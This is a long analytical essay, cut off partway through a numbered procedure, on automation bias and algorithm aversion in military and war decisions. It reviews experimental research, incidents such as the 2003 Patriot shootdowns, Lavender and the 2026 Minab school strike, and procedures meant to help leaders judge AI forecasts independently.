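A government with two weeks to check a forecast may still not check it. Whether it does depends partly on how readily leaders and their staff accept advice from software. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation.

### Two errors and their opposite

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a leader mobilises on a mistaken 70% forecast without asking where the number came from. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a system that tracks armoured brigades may give no warning when the rival loads troops onto ferries, so nobody checks the harbour.

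In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured errors of omission and commission among students flying a simulated aircraft. Some of the students had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When it failed to prompt them, they responded to 59% of events, while students with no computer responded to 97%. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two times in three, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. More recent military experiments have unfortunately concentrated on errors of commission, although a surprise attack is likely to involve something the software wasn't programmed to detect.

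The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Aversion can also kill people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

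A machine's record affects whether people trust it too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Years of correct forecasts that no crisis was coming might therefore make analysts complacent just before the first serious mistake. One expensive false alarm could instead make them distrust later warnings. Israel's alert in May 1973, which followed a human warning, may have had that effect.

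### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest military experiment on the subject, testing 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft, with some features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

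People changed their answers 23% of the time. The advice was random, so it would have contradicted about half of their first answers. If few people abandoned an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. That is a lot of deference to random advice, but people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice, and the participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden.

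Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder pictures raised it by 3.5 points. Knowledge of AI made more difference. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time after AI advice, those with a modest amount switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months might be close to the middle group, which switched most often. Switching can be the right choice, though, because half of the advice was correct, and people who switch less often also miss some good advice.

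Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table shows how often each group changed its answers.

| Adviser | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
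| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(The paper's summary statistics put the overall rates higher, at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the cadets switch much less often on either count.)

The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, but the civilians hardly did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which would remain if a confident officer replaced the software.

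Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the young civilians, so they needed less help. The civilians also took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture would have been enough to answer correctly, the civilians still followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

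### Decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. A robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and the most humanlike robot was only modestly more persuasive than the least humanlike. The study compared robots only with each other, so it can't show whether the same random advice from a person would have lowered accuracy as much.

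People seem to be more guarded when a machine offers moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, gave participants military dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a human. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. Their explanations are weak evidence of what influenced them, because people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. A leader might also reject a computer's opinion on whether a first strike is justified but accept its 70% forecast as fact, even though the forecast may be the main justification for the strike.

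### Officers and forecasters

In these experiments people identified things that were already there, while a strategic forecast concerns something that has not happened. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published a set of experiments that included forecasts. Participants made an estimate, saw some advice and could then revise their answer. The usual measure of the advice's influence is how far people move towards it:

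weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A leader who thinks an attack is 30% likely, sees a forecast of 70% and settles on 60% has given the forecast a weight of 0.75.

Ordinary people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But American national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This result is closer to the two-week case than any result involving pictures of aircraft, and it suggests that experienced officials may trust machines too little. However, it predates modern chatbots, and officials who now use AI every day may have become more trusting.

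Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has used survey experiments to study what kinds of military AI officers at American war colleges, who are much more senior than cadets, would trust and support. Kahn and colleagues summarise research of this kind, including work on cadets, as finding that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". These findings concern attitudes, and an officer who favours strict oversight in a questionnaire might still accept a machine's answer when tired on duty.

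None of these experiments tested a head of government or asked anyone to choose between waiting, mobilising and striking first. The Carnegie Endowment's simulated Taiwan crisis, in which the AI slowed players down, came closer, but one exercise can't establish how leaders usually behave.

### Feeling responsible and taking the blame

People might defer to a machine and still regard the decision as their own. Adriana Salatino and colleagues tested this in 2025 with military cadets who played drone operators and chose whether to attack enemies when doing so might harm civilians. The cadets decided alone in some rounds and with support from an aggressive or cautious AI in others. The AI influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases, and they rated themselves less responsible when either AI was involved. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the difficult cases,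 so the lower ratings do not mean that they felt uninvolved.

Delegating a task can affect people's behavior more than taking advice does. In experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, also from 2025, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they made the report themselves. When they instead gave a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% chose complete honesty. Setting a goal let people seek higher earnings without telling the machine to lie. A leader who asks software for the option that best "restores deterrence" can similarly avoid saying what they want.

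Leaders also try to anticipate whether other people will blame them. In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors would, doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. If an AI had recommended the standard treatment, people thought it more reasonable to follow the advice than to reject it. If the AI had recommended something unusual, a doctor who rejected that advice and gave the standard treatment got no similar protection. Voters who judged leaders this way would give them little credit for overruling an AI that recommended a first strike, even though restraint is the normal course.

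The studies give some support to the fear that machine advice weakens people's sense of responsibility. But the cadets in Salatino's study made quick choices in a game, and the jurors in Tobia's were judging doctors. A leader who will spend years explaining a war to parliament and the public may feel much more responsible for the decision.

### Patriot missiles and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and got worse because units normally relied on the automated settings. The system mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry noted that the army trained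 Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Soldiers who defer to a machine because the army trained them to may not be showing a psychological bias.

A similar doubt applies to Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, that officers knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using the system this way and said analysts examined targets independently. Kahn and colleagues think that the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

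If they are right, automation bias is the wrong explanation. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds because the computer must be right is deferring to a machine. But a commander who orders the strikes knowing that one name in ten is wrong, or about 3,700 people on +972's figures, has made a moral choice about how many mistakes to tolerate. The same distinction applies to a leader who strikes on a 70% forecast. If the leader understood and accepted the 30% chance of being wrong, a warning about automation bias would not help.

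### The school in Minab

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 relied on AI far more heavily. Senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). On the first day, 28 February, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had fired two cruise missiles at the school and that 157 people died, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including 175 or more in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

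Several accounts agree that American records were out of date. Air Force Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but nobody responsible for the strike saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder describes. Futurism cites a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

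Accounts of the AI's role differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake, because comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software, according to EconoTimes. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site.

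These reports are compatible. People had left the wrong label in a database, the software turned that label into a recommendation, and people approved it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the public evidence does not show whether the school was one of them.

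Calling Minab a case of automation bias also assumes that the staff would have found the error without Maven, and they might not have. As Albergotti points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military, and they could have approved the same target from a typed list. Air Force Times gives Maven's accuracy at identifying objects as about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, which would be a good reason not to defer to it. But a better image classifier would not have helped here unless somebody had run it on images of the school and compared the result with the database.

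The argument that AI contributed is stronger when it rests on speed. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, but a person still needs as long as before to check a target properly. If each check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, or more than sixty eight-hour shifts. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). With too few reviewers, even officers who distrusted the software would have had to approve most of its suggestions without reading them.

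### From targets to wars

A head of government in the two-week case has more time than a Patriot crew and only one decision to make, which ministers, generals and allies will argue about. Horowitz and Kahn cite research that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and the stakes in war are very high. All of this should make a leader less likely than a targeting officer to accept a machine's answer without question.

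Other differences make deference more likely. People in the aircraft experiment relied more on advice when the pictures were harder to read, and no photograph can show a leader a rival's intentions. Acting on a forecast can also destroy the evidence against it, so a leader has little chance to discover that they have trusted the system too much.

The leader may also defer to the machine without knowing it. Before the 70% forecast reaches the briefing, junior staff have accepted the machine's tank count, approved hundreds of alerts and dismissed hundreds more. Their work is fast, repetitive and dull, much like targeting, so the evidence from targeting applies more to these staff, whose errors can still start a war, than to the leader who acts on the forecast.

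### When institutions defer

In Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the sociologist Anthony King complains that writers treat military AI as a technology and ignore the organisations around it. Toni Erskine and another sociologist, Jenny Davis, have tried to correct this omission in work on decisions about war. They argue that a whole state can come to defer to machines and so lose its ability to learn from mistakes.

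A state learns, in their account, when it examines what it did and then changes its rules or structure, so that the improvement survives after the people involved have left. Their example is Britain after the invasion of Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that the war had not been a last resort, and the government then reviewed how ministers receive and discuss advice on national security. Erskine and Davis give four ways in which AI could obstruct this process:

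- New flows of information may bypass the committees and chains of command that used to review decisions.
- An inquiry may be unable to find out why a model produced the forecast that mattered.
- Officials may stop checking the machine's outputs.
- Models trained on the past may favour familiar interpretations and make new ones harder to see.

They call the resulting decline institutional atrophy.

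The third obstacle, institutional automation bias, has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, many individuals defer to the machine and the effects accumulate. Suppose a mistaken forecast passes through four offices on its way to the leader, and each has an independent 50% chance of catching the error. The forecast reaches the leader about 6% of the time. If staff trust the machine enough to cut each office's chance to 20%, it reaches the leader about 41% of the time, more than six times as often.

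In the strong form, the organisation writes deference into its procedures. A ministry might shorten its review of each forecast from two days to two hours because the reviews rarely find problems, and later abolish them. The ministry would then defer to the system even if every analyst distrusted it. The training of Patriot crews in 2003 looks like an early case.

Erskine and Davis offer their argument as a preliminary framework for others to test. So far the evidence is thin, and the Minab case offers evidence for and against it. The loss of the analyst's 2019 note was a failure of institutional learning that happened without AI. After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This fairly quick reform counts against the idea that organisations using AI stop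 learning. But the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school, and Associated Press (2026) found that more than 120 days later there was still no final public account. More AI would be the right remedy if the new checks use fresh images and public records, but checks that rely on the same old database will repeat its errors.

### Judgement out of practice

Neil Renic, who doubts that software can judge a war's chance of success, also fears that leaders who hand hard cases to a machine will gradually lose their moral and political wisdom. He thinks such wisdom comes from practice, from struggling with those cases and living with the results. Erskine warns similarly, in the collection of policy briefs, that automation bias can make decision-makers less likely to "use (and maintain)" their own judgement. Like Erskine and Davis's claim, this is mainly an argument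 from how the skill works, and nobody has tested it by measuring leaders' political wisdom before and after they began using AI.

A 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń offers a partial test from medicine. It looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics did without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool that helps spot growths. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop. Also, spotting a growth is a matter of attention, which may fade faster than political judgement.

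*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 paper, reported experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical task with help from an AI that always made the same kind of error. When the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it went on making that error, with no sign of the decline expected if they had only needed time to readjust. They had apparently learned the AI's rule, and they also applied it to ambiguous images on which they had received no AI help. An analyst who has spent two years with a system that overrates troop movements might likewise go on overrating them after the ministry has scrapped the system. An independent second opinion from that analyst would then provide less protection than it seems to.

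Renic's worry may apply less to heads of government than to the analysts who advise them. Leaders decide on war so rarely that they have little practice to lose, whereas analysts estimate rivals' intentions every working day. If the AI assistants that the CIA has promised its staff write the first drafts of these forecasts, an analyst could reach a senior post with very little experience of making forecasts unaided, despite having edited thousands.

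## Procedures that make leaders form their own judgement

Leaders misread forecasts long before software produced any. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that issued the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1961 military planners told President Kennedy that landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance" of success. The general who wrote the phrase later said he had meant about 30%.

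### Agreed words and plain numbers

After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring better standards of analysis. The law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which binds every American intelligence organisation (McMahon, 2024). The version in *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015) gives analysts a fixed scale of words for probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

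On this scale, the attack in the two-week case is "likely", but so is an attack with a 56% chance. The leader could not tell from the word whether the forecast was above the 60% threshold in the earlier calculation.

In survey experiments in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received estimates in words. This is evidence against the common objection that the precision of numbers makes leaders reckless. However, when the professionals had to make estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating.

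### Confidence and dissent

A probability does not show how good the evidence behind it is, so American analysts often add a level of confidence: high, moderate or low. Directive 203 forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The rule has not ended the confusion. According to a paper that the National Intelligence University (2024) completed in 2019, nobody has clearly defined the levels, agencies use different criteria, and most reports seem to default to "moderate". The paper also gives an example of a nonsensical pairing, in which analysts are almost certain that one country will invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement, and so have no grounds for near-certainty.

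Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a statement of confidence is more useful when it describes how far an estimate might move if analysts learned more. "70%, but Thursday's satellite images will probably move it to 90% or 30%" gives the leader a reason to wait until Thursday, which "70%, with moderate confidence" does not. They also argue that a range adds nothing to a single figure when a leader is choosing between actions, since the leader has to act on some point within it. By that reasoning, when the aide in the earlier case cut both a range and a warning about testing from the leader's slide, cutting the warning did more harm.

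Directive 203 also tells analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on, assess plausible alternatives, name signs that would change their judgement, and bring significant disagreements between agencies to the reader's attention. ODNI's *ICD 505*, the American directive on AI in intelligence, relies on these same standards to address analytic bias. But recording a disagreement helps only if the leader hears of it. In the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A White House official admitted the next year that President Bush had not read all of the estimate.

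### The bin Laden estimates

In the spring of 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the head of the CIA team pursuing him put the chance as high as 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%. A red team, a group assigned to challenge the evidence, said 30% or 40%. President Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

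If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% were equally credible, the sensible figure was their average, 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think that Obama gave the low estimates too much weight, and that the red team's figure deserved less weight than the others because its job was to be sceptical. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes this reading and denies that Obama meant 50/50 as a probability. He may have meant that nobody knew. Even so, anyone who orders a raid has judged, at least roughly, that the target is likely enough to be there to justify the danger.

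Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence, which Morell said was true in this case. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a state will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but both would go higher if they shared what they knew. If the two clues were independent, the combined chance would be 84% by Bayes' theorem. Before averaging a machine's 70% forecast with analysts' 40% estimate, a leader therefore needs to know whether both were based on the same evidence.

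Obama also could not decide what to do about the compound from a probability alone. Bombing it would have risked fewer American lives but might have left no proof of who had died. A helicopter raid was more dangerous, but the soldiers could identify bin Laden, or leave if he was not there. Obama chose the raid, which could have made sense whether the chance that bin Laden was there was 50% or 69%. Bin Laden was there, but we can't tell from one result whose estimate was best.

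### Estimating before seeing the forecast

People can rely less on a machine's judgement by writing down their own estimate first. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to give a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often than those who saw the findings immediately, and they took no longer. But they agreed less whether the AI was right or wrong, so their greater independence did not necessarily make them more accurate. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

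A head of government is rarely a skilled forecaster, and a leader who has written "30%" may feel obliged to defend that number. It makes more sense for advisers to record probabilities and for the leader to record which action they would choose if the probability were 30%, 60% or 90%. A leader who writes that only a 90% chance would justify a strike, and then wants to strike at 70%, has to explain what changed. This version of the procedure is untested.

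People are also bad at combining their own view with a machine's. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and didn't account for the overlap between the two. Advisers could likewise count the same brigades at the border twice, once in their own estimates and once in the machine's.

### Delays and demands for reasons

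Software can also be designed to slow its users down. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, these people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also liked the software less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. A minister who dislikes such a system can order staff to remove the delay.

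Explanations alone seem to be a weak safeguard. In experiments with members of the public, Zhang found that people relied too much on AI, particularly when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. Showing them which features had led to a recommendation did not solve the problem. Intelligence analysts who use a system every day to answer hard questions meet both conditions.

Asking people to justify themselves works better. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that students in a flight simulator made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This was a laboratory task, and a written justification may not have the same effect, since an official can now ask a chatbot to write it. It is harder for an adviser to avoid thinking about a forecast when they have to explain it aloud to a sceptical minister.

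These procedures take time, which governments often lack only because of their own choices. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes inherent shortages of time from induced ones. A missile ten minutes from its target creates an inherent shortage. In the two-week case, a rule that every forecast must reach the leader within an hour would create an induced one. In the policy briefs collected by Erskine, Renic recommends keeping some slack in these decisions even though it looks inefficient. A two-day review would use one-seventh of the warning time in this case, and the leader could order defensive precautions meanwhile.

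### Evidence without a verdict

A system can show the evidence for and against each possibility, without giving a probability or a recommendation, and leave the conclusion to the user. Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues tried this in 2024 with people estimating house prices. Participants who saw only the evidence made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation, and they relied on the AI less when it was wrong. They also ignored it slightly more often when it was right.

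Intelligence analysts have long used a similar pen-and-paper method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. They list the possible explanations and mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one. When Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts in 2019, they found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and it may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate. Many of the analysts also skipped steps. This result deserves more weight than that of the house-price study, because the participants did this kind of work for a living.

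Results were more encouraging in a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 32 professional pilots had to decide where to divert a flight. Continuous information about the surrounding airports helped them think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both this information and recommendations. But the pilots already knew how to divert an aircraft, whereas a new prime minister shown similar information about a rival's army might not know which item mattered.

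A list of evidence can also mislead. If software always shows four points for an attack and four against, a leader may assume the odds are equal, even if one intercepted order outweighs everything else on the screen. Showing the evidence first and then the probability is therefore better than leaving the probability out.

### A forecast for each action

A forecast that gives a separate probability for each of the leader's options is hard to mistake for an instruction. Given "70% if you wait, 85% if you mobilise openly, 55% if you hold talks", a leader is encouraged to compare the options. Such forecasts can also stay accurate when a single forecast cannot because the response to it changes the outcome. Whether they improve leaders' decisions is largely untested.

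The outcomes also need careful definition. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia. The oracle replied that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. The forecast for his chosen action was correct, but it did not specify which empire would fall, which he needed to know before deciding.

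Probasco and colleagues say that predictions of human decisions need more scrutiny than those based on physical laws, and that some uncertainty about an enemy's next move will always remain. Making a separate forecast for each action increases the number of such predictions. With five options and three outcomes (no attack, a limited attack, a full invasion), a leader would face fifteen probabilities, most of them about situations that have never occurred. Staff might sensibly show only the chance of a full invasion under each option at first, and give the rest if asked.

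### Arguing the contrary

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to argue against its own prevailing view. The office still existed in October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel by surprise. An organisation can therefore have an official dissenter and still ignore the warning. The failure in 2023 doesn't prove the idea is useless, since nobody can count the mistakes the office prevented.

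Genuine disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision. Groups whose members really disagreed were less likely to look only for information that supported their favourite option. Appointing a devil's advocate helped less. A leader should therefore look first for someone who already doubts the forecast, and appoint a critic only if nobody does.

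Software may also be able to serve as the critic. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model that argued against another AI's recommendation could help groups rely on that recommendation more appropriately, without adding much to their workload. The groups were doing an ordinary laboratory task. In a crisis, a critic model trained on the same data as the forecasting system might miss the same things.

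Critics can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA invited outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. A critic who always argues that the danger is greater could push a leader into war, so the critic in the two-week case has to examine the arguments for a strike as hard as the arguments for waiting.

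### Practice with a system that fails

People can learn to check a machine by seeing it go wrong. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The aid made mistakes during training for some of them, while the others were only told that it could. The people who had experienced mistakes later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. An intelligence agency could do something similar by including failed past forecasts in analysts' exercises without telling them which ones had failed.

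The evidence for general training in forecasting is stronger. Welton Chang and colleagues studied four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence. Less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores, a measure of forecast accuracy, by a modest 6% to 11% compared with those of people who had no training.

CSET recommends that militaries thoroughly train everyone who operates their decision-support systems, set exams for those involved in lethal operations, and regularly certify the units that use the systems. Ministers are unlikely to sit an exam, but they could take part in a two-hour exercise in which the forecast is wrong.

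### Experts, sceptics and better intuition

Three contributors to Erskine's research project disagree about where to put the most effort. Jenny Davis would begin with who makes the decision, and wants "experts in the loop", meaning senior officers and intelligence specialists who are central to the decision and have enough technical training to understand the AI's output. Technicians alone would not be enough, because someone who understands the model may know nothing about the adversary.

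Some civilian evidence supports this. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The call workers, who could look up other information about each family, followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on such systems, adds that people override errors more easily if they have experience of deciding without the machine. Davis's proposal is difficult to apply in a democracy, however, because elected politicians who are not experts usually make the final decision on war. Specialists can make sure a president understands the forecast, but they cannot make the decision themselves.

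Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies international security, puts more faith in training and organised scepticism. Heng suggests role-playing games and short stories about AI in crises, along with a permanent "challenge function" whose staff question the AI's output in ordinary times as well as emergencies. A red team has to be close enough to senior leaders to be heard, but not so close that it starts to share their views. Above all, those leaders have to welcome bad news. Heng's model is the handbook that Britain's defence ministry produced in response to the Iraq Inquiry, which encourages everyone to challenge assumptions.

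Heng recognises that training could make analysts overconfident. In the aircraft experiment, people who knew a little about AI deferred to it most, so a half-day course that teaches ministers the vocabulary of AI might do harm. Exercises in which ministers follow a bad forecast and see the result seem safer.

The philosopher Karina Vold makes the most hopeful case for using AI to help military commanders decide. Commanders rely heavily on intuition, and when time is very short, US Army guidance lets them tell their staff to develop only one plan. Vold thinks AI could compare many more plans in the same time, show commanders how a situation might develop, and warn them when they are too tired to think clearly, while leaving the decision to them. She does not claim these benefits outweigh the risks, and she warns that people who depend on such systems may lose skills and become easier to manipulate.

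The first of these benefits could matter a great deal in the two-week case, where adding defensive preparation to the options made a strike the worse choice. Software that suggested preparation might prevent a war. But if it showed only the three options it ranked highest, it could just as easily hide an option from leaders.

The case for relying on intuition is weaker for heads of government than for commanders. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can trust expert intuition only in fairly regular situations where they have had plenty of practice and feedback. Commanders get practice and feedback from repeated exercises, but heads of government rarely do.

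### Deciding in advance

Some military decisions leave no time for any of these methods. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that armed forces are moving from Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop towards "predict-act", in which a machine acts as soon as its confidence in a prediction passes a set level. Some air-defence systems already work this way. White wants commanders to use their judgement beforehand, by choosing that level. They would require near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less during fast defensive operations, such as shooting down incoming missiles.

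White also proposes "circuit-breakers" that would alert commanders to possible deception, and an automatic response to uncertainty that would be defensive or passive. Specialist teams would try to fool the system, and staff would face random "cognitive audits" in which they had to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-made plan. They may be unable to do that with a large neural network, but they could make their own plan from the same evidence and compare the two.

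White's warning about what could go wrong comes from finance. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another cut the value of American shares by roughly a trillion dollars within minutes. The same event offers some evidence for circuit-breakers. Automatic rules at a Chicago exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. Unlike an exchange, which can stop every trader at once, a government can pause only its own forces.

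Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* gives another reason to form the judgement beforehand. It argues that a person who tries to overrule a machine in a fast battle has the same limited information as the machine and far less capacity to process it. That is a good argument when the decision takes seconds, but a leader with two weeks can learn things that nobody could have known when setting the threshold.

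A threshold set in advance is a judgement about a type of case. Suppose a leader decides in January that a 90% forecast will justify a strike. In June the forecast reaches 91%, but the rival has just replaced its defence minister and asked for talks. The leader did not consider either fact in January. The right threshold also depends on the alternatives to a strike, so if the government has built new shelters since January, the old figure is out of date.

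Whether a threshold permits an action or triggers it also matters, and only a threshold that permits is defensible for a decision to start a war. A rule never to strike when the forecast is below 90% prevents a frightened leader from acting on weak evidence, but still requires a decision when the forecast is 95%. If the rule is instead to strike whenever the forecast reaches 90%, that decision is removed. The leader who set such a rule would be responsible for the war that followed, yet nobody would have judged whether that particular war was justified.

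Even the first kind needs a calibrated system, because one as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey would produce forecasts above a 90% threshold far too often.

Rules about when to stop are easier to defend. A government might decide on the day it mobilises that it will send reservists home if the forecast stays below 30% for a week, unless the cabinet votes otherwise. Without such a rule, leaders may keep an army at the border because withdrawing it would look like admitting a mistake. The rival could exploit the rule by hiding its preparations for a week, which is a good reason to keep the rule secret and let the cabinet override it.

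### The two-week case as a procedure

Nobody has tested a complete procedure of this kind on a decision about war. The steps below use the methods that have the best evidence or need the fewest resources. Together they would take about two days.

1. **Define the attack.** Staff agree on a question that events can settle, such as whether at least one brigade will cross the border within fourteen days.
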